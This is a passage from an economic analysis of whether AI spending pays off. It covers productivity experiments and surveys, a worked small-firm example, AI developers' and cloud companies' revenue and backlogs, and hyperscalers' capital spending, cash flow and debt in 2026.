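Fang and colleagues estimated that the four successful applications with detailed data would bring in about $5 of extra sales per consumer a year, without subtracting the cost of building and running the AI. Shoppers in the chatbot experiment spent $1.86 each on average, so the chatbot added about 27 cents per shopper. If the retailer kept 20 cents of each extra dollar after paying for goods and delivery, it would have about 5 cents per shopper to cover the chatbot's cost and any profit. The chatbot could easily have paid for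 itself, since answering a few questions costs little, but the 16.3% rise in sales is not enough to establish that it did.

The retailer's managers tried AI where they thought it most promising, so the average effect across the business would probably be lower. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others advised it. Random assignment makes it hard for such ties to distort a result, though they may influence which experiments researchers study.

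Most experiments are also short. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 new customer service agents. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent, which left no comparison group. A trial like this can show how AI changes conversations over a month, but not whether the company later needs fewer agents or keeps more customers.

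Economists usually have to give up random assignment to follow companies for longer. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly Danish payroll records to track companies that first used AI in 2023. It measures how far their employment moved from its earlier trend and compares that with the same measure for companies without AI. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% further behind its trend than employment at the other companies. The adopters hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off, and the whole effect came from companies with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees.

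Wages did not change, so lower employment should mean a smaller pay bill. That is a saving if the companies did the same work with fewer people. But the Danish economists tracked jobs and pay, not sales, so the companies may have hired less because they were losing customers. Employment at these companies fell 25% below trend in jobs exposed to AI and 7% below trend in other jobs, which makes AI a more likely cause.

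The Danish result conflicts with what executives say. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment. Baslandze and colleagues found that small companies expected AI to increase their staff slightly and large ones expected it to reduce theirs, the reverse of the Danish pattern. Differences in country and timing may explain some of this. An owner who leaves a vacancy unfilled can also easily overlook AI's part in the decision.

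Comparing users with non-users is riskier still. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that higher AI adoption went with higher labor productivity in Europe between 2021 and 2025. Its method controls for lasting differences, such as one country being consistently richer than another, but not for other changes that happen at the same time as adoption. Yotzov and colleagues found that British companies with faster productivity growth were more likely to use AI. AI may make companies more successful, but success may also lead companies to buy AI.

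### How saved hours can fail to reach the accounts

In the earlier example, the accounting firm's AI tool did the work of one employee, who left. Suppose instead that all five employees stay. Each works 2,000 hours a year and costs $120,000, or $60 an hour. Together they prepare 1,000 sets of accounts, which take ten hours each. The tool cuts two hours of drafting from every set, saving 2,000 hours a year. That time is worth $120,000 at $60 an hour, but the firm has not gained any money yet because it still pays the same salaries.

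Employees spend some of the time they save checking the tool's work. It sometimes misreads an invoice or puts an expense in the wrong year, so they spend an extra half hour looking for mistakes in each draft, for a total of 500 hours.

Another 500 hours are used up a little at a time. An employee who finishes 20 minutes early answers email, polishes a report that the client would have accepted anyway, or goes home on time. Employees may value this time highly, but the firm can't bill for it.

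That leaves 1,000 hours, or half of one employee's year, which is too little to leave a position unfilled, so the owner looks for more clients. At the new pace of 8.5 hours a set, the staff could prepare 117 more sets. However, the owner has to review and sign each one and has time for only 40 more, so signing now limits output, as drafting did before. The firm sells 40 extra sets for $40,000, and its employees have 660 hours to spare.

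The owner had budgeted $20,000 for AI, but the firm owes $35,000 because the developer charges by the token and employees ran many drafts several times and attached long documents. With its other costs unchanged, the firm's profit rises by $5,000.

| Stage | Hours left | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 2,000 | $120,000 of paid time |
| After checking | 1,500 | $90,000 of paid time |
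| After time lost in small pieces | 1,000 | $60,000 of paid time |
| Used for extra accounts | 340 | $40,000 of new sales |
| After the AI bill | | $5,000 of extra profit |

The employees could truthfully tell a researcher that AI saves each of them eight hours of drafting a week, and the owner could report a 4% rise in sales per employee. Yet the profit margin has risen only from 10% to 10.1%, a change too small to see on Slok's chart.

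If the owner had trained a second person to sign accounts, the firm could have sold all 117 extra sets, and its profit would have risen by $82,000 minus the cost of training. Most of the gain therefore depends on reorganizing the work around the tool, which takes time and management attention. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar pattern among real companies, where gains in revenue per worker were most closely associated with using AI to improve products or reach customers, rather than with cutting costs alone.

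*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey on the same problem, describes companies that are dealing with the cost of AI and still trying to capture more of the benefits their workers get from it. Nearly a third of respondents said their companies had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. This kind of saving avoids most of the losses in the example, because it lowers costs directly, without anyone having to redeploy an employee's time. But the software seller loses the sale, so the gain may not show up in an average such as Slok's.

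### Fitting the evidence to flat margins

The surveys are consistent with Slok's charts because the gains they report are too small to show up in the charts. At a company with revenue of $550,000 per worker, roughly the S&P 493's level, a gain of 0.29% is worth about $1,600 per worker. Even the 0.8% gain that Baslandze and colleagues calculated for finance and high-skill services would raise a 10% margin to only about 10.7%, and only if the company kept all the extra revenue as profit. The difference between gains this small and none hardly matters to a hyperscaler hoping for much larger AI sales.

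Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the whole country in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all and that it has had little effect on total productivity. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. Companies increasingly link AI to productivity when they talk to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but these statements are so far weak evidence of a gain.

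The experiments' results are much more hopeful, partly because each experiment covers only a small part of a business. If shoppers who ask questions before buying account for 2% of a retailer's sales, a chatbot that raises their spending by 16.3% adds about 0.3% to total sales. A company would need many successful applications, or one in a central part of its business, for shareholders to notice the gain.

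Competition could shrink even that gain, as it did for the accounting firm when its rivals cut their prices. When the online retailer's chatbot persuades someone to buy a coat, the shopper may buy one fewer coat elsewhere, and other retailers can install chatbots later. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition may offset the gains once a whole industry adopts AI.

Both kinds of evidence lag behind the technology. The retail experiments used the AI of 2023 and 2024, and the large executive surveys ended in January 2026. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own have spread since then, mainly at big companies. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were using such systems widely, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Newer systems may well bring larger gains, which should appear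 first at companies that use them heavily.

If American executives are right about the next three years, the gain should show up in profit margins sooner than in revenue per worker. A 2.25% rise in sales per employee could lift a 10% margin to as much as 12% by the end of 2028, if it came without adding costs and competitors didn't force prices down. Even this optimistic case fits the slower of Slok's two timetables, which is two to four years.

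In the meantime, companies may buy much more AI. The online retailer went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025, and its use of in-house AI tools grew twentyfold between 2024 and 2025. For a business with hundreds of millions of customers, even a 2% or 3% gain in sales can justify a large computing bill. Few of the companies in the executive surveys can spread the cost of a new system over that many customers.

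## What customers pay for AI, and who receives it

The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the three months to September. It would take nearly two million companies with that median budget to sustain this rate for a year, and the United States has far fewer companies of that size. Most of the money must come from a smaller number of heavy users, such as tech companies, large corporations and start-ups.

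In the fall of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were collecting between $120 billion and $140 billion a year, and cloud sales at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet were running at about $440 billion a year. Neither figure is the size of the AI market. Much of the cloud revenue is unrelated to AI, and part of the rest is revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic collect from their customers and then pay to the cloud companies to rent computing capacity.

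### Cloud sales and signed contracts

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had its fastest growth in nearly five years in the quarter that ended in September (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew faster still, to $33.17 billion (Xinhua, 2026). Google Cloud grew fastest of the three, with revenue doubling to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026).

Cloud companies also publish their backlog, the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. If a client agrees to rent Larkfield's data center for five years at $33 million a year, Larkfield adds $165 million to its backlog on the day of signing, but records revenue only as it delivers the computing.

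| | Cloud revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth in a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $30.7 billion | 103% | a little over $500 billion |

The AWS backlog figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and Microsoft's comes from its *FY27 Q1* results. Microsoft's figure covers all its business customers, including those that buy only office software. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) gives Google Cloud's backlog as 3.7 trillion, evidently in yuan, and the table shows this converted to dollars.

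Oracle's financial quarters end a month earlier than the others', so its results cover slightly different periods. Its backlog is also much larger relative to its revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the commitments to Oracle at 9.9 times a year's revenue, while AWS's backlog is about three times its current yearly sales. Oracle's revenue was about $57 billion in the year to May 2025 and has grown since, so its customers have probably committed to spend more than $560 billion.

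Cloud companies give growth rates for AI more readily than dollar amounts. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use AI models from many developers. Microsoft's clearest number is for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Huamani (2026) reported in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by June. At $30 a month, the business version's launch price, those seats would bring in about $11 billion a year before the discounts that large customers usually get. Microsoft has also begun to charge for heavy use on top of the subscription. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers billed this way rose by more than 75% in one quarter.

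Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling machines rather than renting them out. Its chief executive called sales of systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips, "a meaningful contributor" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A seller usually records the whole price of a machine on delivery, while rent comes in over years, so Google Cloud will have to keep finding buyers to hold this part of its revenue steady.

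### How Meta earns money from AI

Meta has no large cloud business and uses AI mainly to choose which posts and ads each person sees on Facebook and Instagram. Suppose the accounting firm advertises on Instagram and pays $2 per click. If Meta shows the ad to 1,000 people and ten click, it earns $20. If a better AI model picks people more likely to need an accountant and twelve click, Meta earns $24 from the same number of views. Meta can also show more ads if AI chooses posts that keep people on its apps longer.

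Meta records the extra $4 as advertising revenue, which also grows when the economy does well or when Meta adds users, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth comes from AI. According to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026), the credit rating agency S&P Global cited Meta's limited ability to make money from AI when it lowered its outlook for the company on October 30.

Meta is less exposed than the cloud companies to Torsten Slok's argument that ordinary businesses will cut their token spending. An accounting firm, for example, buys ads from its marketing budget and will keep buying them as long as they bring in clients, even if its own AI tool isn't useful. Some of Meta's advertising revenue also becomes cloud revenue for other companies, because Meta rents computing from them. Amazon listed Meta among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the fall.

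Alphabet's advertising business is harder to judge, since AI may both help and hurt it. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. But growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and Gerut quotes a fund manager who described investors' fear that AI is hurting the search business. AI could be having both effects if people are asking more questions but clicking on fewer ads. Any advertising revenue that Alphabet loses this way should count against what it gains from selling AI.

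### What OpenAI and Anthropic take in

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, so does the lenders' right to them, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no money. Almost all of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year also came from accounting of this kind, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic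 S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

The operating loss, which excludes such charges, is a better guide to the business. It was $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing it bought at short notice. Its costs also included $2 billion in noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin would have been 15%.

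The best recent figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue is the one it gave its investors, which was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report of October 8 cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Patterson and Mallaby mentioned $40 billion in August. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks before the report because investors had raised OpenAI's number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales of its models through cloud companies. OpenAI doesn't count those sales. On the adjusted basis, the two developers are about the same size. Oracle's shares fell 6% and CoreWeave's 8% on the day of the report, though other news may have played a part.

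Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so its accounts give a partial view of OpenAI's losses. Its investments in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.09 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and added $207 million a year later. The later figure combines gains and losses on the investment, so it doesn't show that OpenAI now makes a profit. The change also raised Microsoft's net income growth, which was 32% with OpenAI included and 18% without it.

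### A year's revenue and a run rate

An annualized figure, or run rate, is a short period's revenue scaled up to a year. Amazon multiplies AWS's latest quarterly revenue of $46 billion by four to get $184 billion. Other companies may multiply a single month's revenue by twelve. AWS has not yet sold $184 billion of services in any twelve months, and will do so only if sales hold at their latest level.

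For a mature company, run rate is close to annual revenue, but for one growing as fast as Anthropic it is much higher. Anthropic's run rate was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the calendar year will be about $50 billion. Azure's run rate is also well above its annual revenue. It sold just over $100 billion of services in the financial year to June 2026, and its run rate in the following quarter was about $133 billion.

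A run rate fairly describes how much customers are paying now, and for a growing company it usually underestimates future revenue. It misleads when people compare it with another company's yearly revenue or with a cost due this year. It also gives too much weight to a good month or a large one-off sale, such as a shipment of TPU systems.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding developers' AI revenue to cloud companies' AI revenue counts some of the same money twice. In the example from earlier sections, the developer reports the accounting firm's $20,000 as AI revenue, and Larkfield reports the $12,000 of it that the developer pays for computing. The total is $32,000, but the firm, the only end customer, paid $20,000.

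Suppose the developer also raises $10,000 from investors and spends it on more of Larkfield's computers to train its next model.

| | Accounting firm's money only | With investors' money |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Larkfield's revenue | $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Sum | $32,000 | $42,000 |
| Paid by the accounting firm | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Larkfield has nearly doubled its sales and reported them honestly. But the accounting firm wants no more AI than before, and Larkfield will lose the extra $10,000 when the investors stop paying.

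Real companies' revenues overlap about as much as those in the example. Sean reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. Adding Anthropic's revenue to its suppliers' revenue counts most of that spending twice.

Counting only the developers' revenue avoids this problem but creates smaller ones. It leaves out AI that hyperscalers sell under their own names, such as Copilot, and whatever Meta earns because AI improves its advertising. Some double counting also remains. If the accounting firm buys bookkeeping software with AI built in, the software company pays the developer for tokens and charges the firm for the whole product. The range of $120 billion to $140 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers, at their September 2026 pace, and a rough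 lower bound on what final users paid for AI.

### When a supplier invests in its customer

In the example, the $10,000 came from outside investors, but it could have come from Larkfield. Suppose Larkfield buys $10 million of new shares in the developer, which spends the money renting Larkfield's computers. Larkfield records the shares as an asset and the rent as revenue. Its profit rises, although it has only got its own money back, minus what it spent on electricity.

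Circular financing of this kind can still be sensible. Larkfield now owns part of the developer, so if the developer later finds many customers, Larkfield gains from both the rent and the shares. If the customers don't come, Larkfield loses the rent, as any landlord does when a tenant fails, and also the $10 million.

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036 and must pay Amazon any shortfall. Amazon's stake in Anthropic brought it a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. There was no such gain a year later, so Amazon's net income fell slightly even though its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. Microsoft likewise owns part of OpenAI and is a major supplier to it, and Alphabet has the same relationship with Anthropic.

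In some deals, a supplier also guarantees its customer's payments. 徐 describes a site in Ohio where SB Energy, a SoftBank group company, is building a data center for OpenAI to rent. Nvidia supplies the chips and guarantees the lease. Tobias Adrian, an adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that because AI companies have so many investments in one another, losses at one could spread quickly to the others.

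Probably little of the AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 is circular, because its customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter, more than the $9.9 billion it spent on computing. A year earlier, when it took in $1.4 billion a quarter, it relied much more on investors' money. However, some of its customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, and no accounts show how many. OpenAI has disclosed much less about its finances, and it has promised to pay Oracle about $60 billion a year from 2027, which is more than its annualized revenue in September.

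### How much of the backlog depends on two developers

Anthropic is due to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Sean reports. It is also due to pay Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. These amounts equal nearly a quarter of Google Cloud's backlog, 19% of AWS's and 7% of Microsoft's. The shares are approximate because Anthropic changed its Google contract as late as October and has already used some of the computing.

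OpenAI's share of cloud providers' backlogs is larger than Anthropic's where it is known. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. If OpenAI still owes about the same amount, OpenAI and Anthropic together make up close to half of Microsoft's backlog. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, for about $300 billion, could be up to half of Oracle's backlog. OpenAI has also signed with AWS, so AI developers' share of AWS's backlog must be higher than Anthropic's 19%.

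These contracts are hard to cancel. Anthropic can cancel its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it, though it can also drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Strict terms protect a cloud company if a customer needs less computing than it expected, but not if the customer runs out of money. The cloud company would then have to find another customer, probably when other AI developers are also in trouble.

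Anthropic is in no immediate danger of missing its payments. Its commitments require it to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, and it has $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. To cover those payments from the 58% of revenue it now spends on computing, it would need about $120 billion in revenue over that year. Revenue would have to grow 25% a quarter, about half its latest rate. Its ability to pay in later years is much less certain, because it has signed commitments totaling $895.4 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the September 2026 rate.

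### Scarce computing and falling token prices

Hyperscalers answer such worries by saying they can't build fast enough. Andy Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

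Jassy has an incentive to describe demand this way, but Anthropic's costs support his account. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. If data centers were standing empty, their owners would be offering discounts to customers who could start immediately. Google Cloud's operating margin also rose from about 24% to 36% in a year, which would be surprising if it had too much capacity.

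*How CFOs can tell if AI is actually creating value* (Estrada, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 83% of finance chiefs planned to raise their AI budgets by more than 15% over the next two years. That is hard to reconcile with Slok's claim that mainstream companies are cutting back, though companies can drop plans more easily than contracts. Only 31% of the same finance chiefs called the results of AI in their own departments strongly positive. Many seem to be spending because they fear falling behind, and they may not continue if the results stay mixed.

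The case against the hyperscalers has more to do with price. In July, Slok pointed out in *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026) that token prices were still falling and that, among the 20 most-used models, Chinese ones now processed more tokens than American ones. He wrote that if both trends continued, forecasts of the hyperscalers' cash flow might prove too optimistic. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, thinks competition from open models, which anyone may download and run, is slowly reducing AI companies' profits.

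If Chinese models process 60% of all tokens at a tenth of the American price, they collect only about 13% of the revenue. Price cuts have so far cost Anthropic fairly little. It estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The cuts may even have contributed to that increase, if customers used Claude more because it was cheaper.

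Cheap models threaten developers more directly than they threaten cloud companies, which can rent out computers to run anyone's model. Amazon's Bedrock offers Chinese models from Moonshot and Z.ai alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* reports that Jassy expects six to eight equally good leading models within two or three years, with most companies using several. That would help Amazon as a seller of computing but hurt it as a shareholder in Anthropic, and it would make the $110 billion in Amazon's backlog less safe.

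Suppose the accounting firm switches to an open model and pays Larkfield $4,000 a year to run it. The developer loses its $20,000. Larkfield keeps the whole payment, but its revenue from the firm still falls from $12,000 to $4,000. A smaller model needs fewer chips, so Larkfield can rent the spare ones to others. To earn as much as before, it needs three times as much of this cheaper work, from the firm or from new clients.

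The number of tokens processed on Amazon's Bedrock rose nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on the service rose nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price per token fell by about 60%, but Amazon's revenue from Bedrock still rose nearly sevenfold.

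## Hyperscalers' spending, cash flow and debts in their accounts

The hyperscalers' spending on data centers is growing even faster than their cloud revenue. The five companies' capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

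### Spending and plans

| | Capital spending, latest quarter | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | About $220 billion in 2026, significantly more in 2027 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | Up to $205 billion in 2026, $300 billion in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion in the year to June 2027 |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027 |

Amazon's figures come from 鲍's account of its October earnings call, and Oracle's quarterly figure comes from Moltzen. The rest come from ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The table lists Alphabet's two plans under 2026 and 2027. ServerNews dates them a year later, which is almost certainly wrong because Alphabet is already spending at a rate of $205 billion a year.

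Amazon's plan also covers robots, chips and satellites. Amazon raised it from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, D'Innocenzio reports. It spent $128 billion in 2025. Microsoft has trimmed its plan slightly, from $175 billion. It spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to average a little under $42 billion in the next three quarters to stay within $170 billion.

Williams, in the charts cited earlier, counted $230 billion of capital spending by the five companies in the third quarter. The four in the table account for about $201 billion of that, which leaves a rough estimate of nearly $30 billion for Meta. The true figure may be several billion higher, because companies differ in whether they count leased equipment.

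### Cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle

Moltzen reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in cash between July and September. Amazon reports that its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by the same amount over twelve months. Both figures are correct, and the match is a coincidence.

Amazon's operating cash flow was $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, an average of about $42 billion a quarter, so $42.4 billion is a normal amount for one quarter. The total for the twelve months to June was $161.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Replacing a quarter of about $35.5 billion from a year earlier with one of $42.4 billion would raise that total to $168.3 billion.

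Amazon's free cash flow for the quarter alone was therefore about minus $33.5 billion. Moltzen gives a larger shortfall of $35 billion because he uses spending of $77.3 billion, apparently without subtracting Amazon's proceeds from equipment sales and incentives.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
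| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

The first two rows come from the results Amazon (2026) published in February, and the third from those it published in the spring. Capital spending here is the difference between the other two columns. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 45% in 21 months, so its existing business is getting stronger, but capital spending grew 171%. Andy Jassy's argument that negative free cash flow is an ordinary stage of growth depends on spending growth eventually slowing, and Amazon's plan for 2027 delays that by at least a year.

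Alphabet came closer to covering its capital spending with operating cash flow. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion, which implies operating cash flow of about $42 billion, almost the same as Amazon's. If Alphabet's capital spending reaches $300 billion in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter, its operating cash flow would have to rise by more than 75% to cover it.

Oracle's cash flow is harder to interpret because Moltzen gives operating cash flow of $23.1 billion and capital spending of $28.5 billion without naming the period. The capital spending is almost certainly for one quarter, June to August 2026, because $28.5 billion is less than a third of what Oracle plans to spend in the year to May 2027.

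The $23.1 billion is surprisingly high for the same quarter. Oracle's sales averaged about $14 billion a quarter in the year to May 2025 and, despite growth since then, were probably still below $23.1 billion. Customers paying in advance could explain the difference. If they did, the $5.4 billion shortfall makes Oracle's finances look better than they are, because Oracle still has to supply computing it has already been paid for. If the $23.1 billion covers a full year instead, the shortfall for the quarter was much larger.

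Microsoft and Meta probably face the same pressure. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects all five companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026.

### Bonds sold in 2026

Brill, the bond manager at Invesco, published a count of the hyperscalers' 2026 bond sales on November 30.

| | In dollars | In other currencies | Total |
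|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | $36 billion | $99 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion | | $25 billion |
| All four | $158 billion | $71 billion | $229 billion |

Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds about four weeks before Brill wrote that it had issued no debt in 2026. ServerNews reports that Microsoft expected the sale to close on November 4, and Moltzen cites Microsoft's filing with the securities regulator, which lists notes due in 2046.

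Brill's count seems to stop just before that sale. From October 29 to November 5, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion, by Moltzen's count. Adding those amounts to Brill's total gives about $296 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites estimates of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies. The low end matches Brill's total, and the high end matches the total with the later sales. Alphabet then borrowed 6 billion Canadian dollars on November 19, bringing the five companies' total to about $300 billion.

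A hyperscaler's bond sales can be much larger than its cash shortfall. Amazon sold $99 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice its free cash outflow over the twelve months to September. Some of the rest is presumably for 2027, when Amazon plans to spend more. Nobody can trace a given bond to a given data center, because companies leave open how they will use the money. Microsoft told investors it might use its $25 billion from bonds for capital spending, share buybacks, acquisitions or repaying old debt.

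The need to refinance old debt explains little of the borrowing. The hyperscaler bonds Moltzen lists as due in 2027 total about $15 billion, a twentieth of the bonds the five companies sold in 2026.

Hyperscalers also raise money from sources other than bonds. ServerNews reports that Amazon has arranged up to $80 billion of financing for equipment deliveries from early 2027 to the fall of 2028. Oracle was selling $10 billion of new shares alongside $10 billion of notes.

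### Why totals for AI debt differ

| Total | Who counted it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $368 billion | Bloomberg | Debt that cloud companies and data center developers sold in 2026, to late October |
| $599 billion | A market estimate | AI-related debt sold in 2026 |
| Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | Debt tied to advanced computing sold in 2026, to October |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve | Public debt tied to advanced computing that borrowers have yet to repay |

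Bloomberg's $368 billion total probably includes bonds from some weaker borrowers. EconoTimes describes the total as investment-grade bonds, but 董, who cites it in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, compares it with worldwide sales of both investment-grade and lower-rated bonds.

The Federal Reserve's total, from its *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, instead counts debt connected to advanced computing. It includes public bonds, as well as securities sold to large institutions that can resell them to one another. It excludes loans and notes that a borrower places directly with a few investors. The Fed says these private deals make the full amount hard to measure. EconoTimes puts totals that include lower-rated borrowers between $570 billion and $680 billion, a range that contains the market estimate of $599 billion.

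These totals overlap, though none fully contains another, so adding them would count Amazon's bonds several times. The $1.1 trillion is outstanding debt rather than issuance, so it includes bonds from earlier years that are still unpaid. If Larkfield sells $60 million of bonds this year and still owes $20 million from earlier years, its issuance is $60 million and its outstanding debt is $80 million.

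The Fed also counted more than $150 billion of 2026 bonds from the largest investment-grade companies that operate data centers. That is close to the $158 billion of dollar bonds in Brill's count, so the Fed may have left out bonds in euros, yen and other currencies.

The hyperscalers have become dominant borrowers in one part of the bond market. The Fed's 31% share for advanced computing covers only investment-grade bonds from American nonfinancial companies. Bloomberg's $368 billion is less than 6% of the $6.61 trillion of bonds that companies, banks and governments sold worldwide. Amazon has become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

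### A lease, a separate company and a guarantee

Leases that have not yet begun make up a large part of hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet commitments. Suppose a company agrees to rent a data center for 15 years at $8 million a year, and the landlord needs a year to finish building it. The company has committed to pay $120 million, but none of that appears on its balance sheet during construction.

When Larkfield moves in, it records a lease liability of about $78 million, the present value of 15 payments of $8 million at 6% interest. The commitment is therefore off the balance sheet only until then. The payments total $120 million, but that figure overstates the commitment compared with a bond because it includes interest. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases yet to start around mid-2026, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

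Larkfield could also rent from a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows to build a single data center. Say investors put $10 million into the vehicle, which borrows another $90 million to build a $100 million data center. Lenders agree because they trust Larkfield to pay the rent.

The vehicle carries more debt than Larkfield did in the earlier example, where it borrowed $60 million and used $40 million of its own cash. If the data center loses 15% of its value, the vehicle's investors lose everything and its lenders are no longer fully covered, whereas Larkfield's lenders would still have been covered after a 40% fall. Van Nieuwerburgh makes the same point about the whole industry, that a hyperscaler's own debt can look low while the data centers it rents carry a great deal.

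Lenders to such a vehicle worry that the tenant may leave before they are repaid. Meta rents its campus in Louisiana and also guarantees the value of the buildings at the end of the lease. Suppose Larkfield can leave after five years but promises that the data center will then be worth at least $60 million. If it leaves and the data center sells for $35 million, it must pay the other $25 million. Meta has recorded no liability for its own guarantee because it considers payment improbable. But data center prices would be lowest when the industry had built too many, and Meta would then also have idle buildings of its own.

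Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases in Ohio, but it pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying and doesn't fix the default. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years. Among the hyperscalers, Alphabet has given $43.8 billion of similar support to data center vehicles.

### How much the accounts leave out

The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of these commitments at seven companies, the five hyperscalers plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Their recorded debt is much smaller. According to Lichtenberg, Fed governor Michael Barr said on November 16 that it should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) states that it had already passed that amount by June, but Barr's version is more likely to be right.

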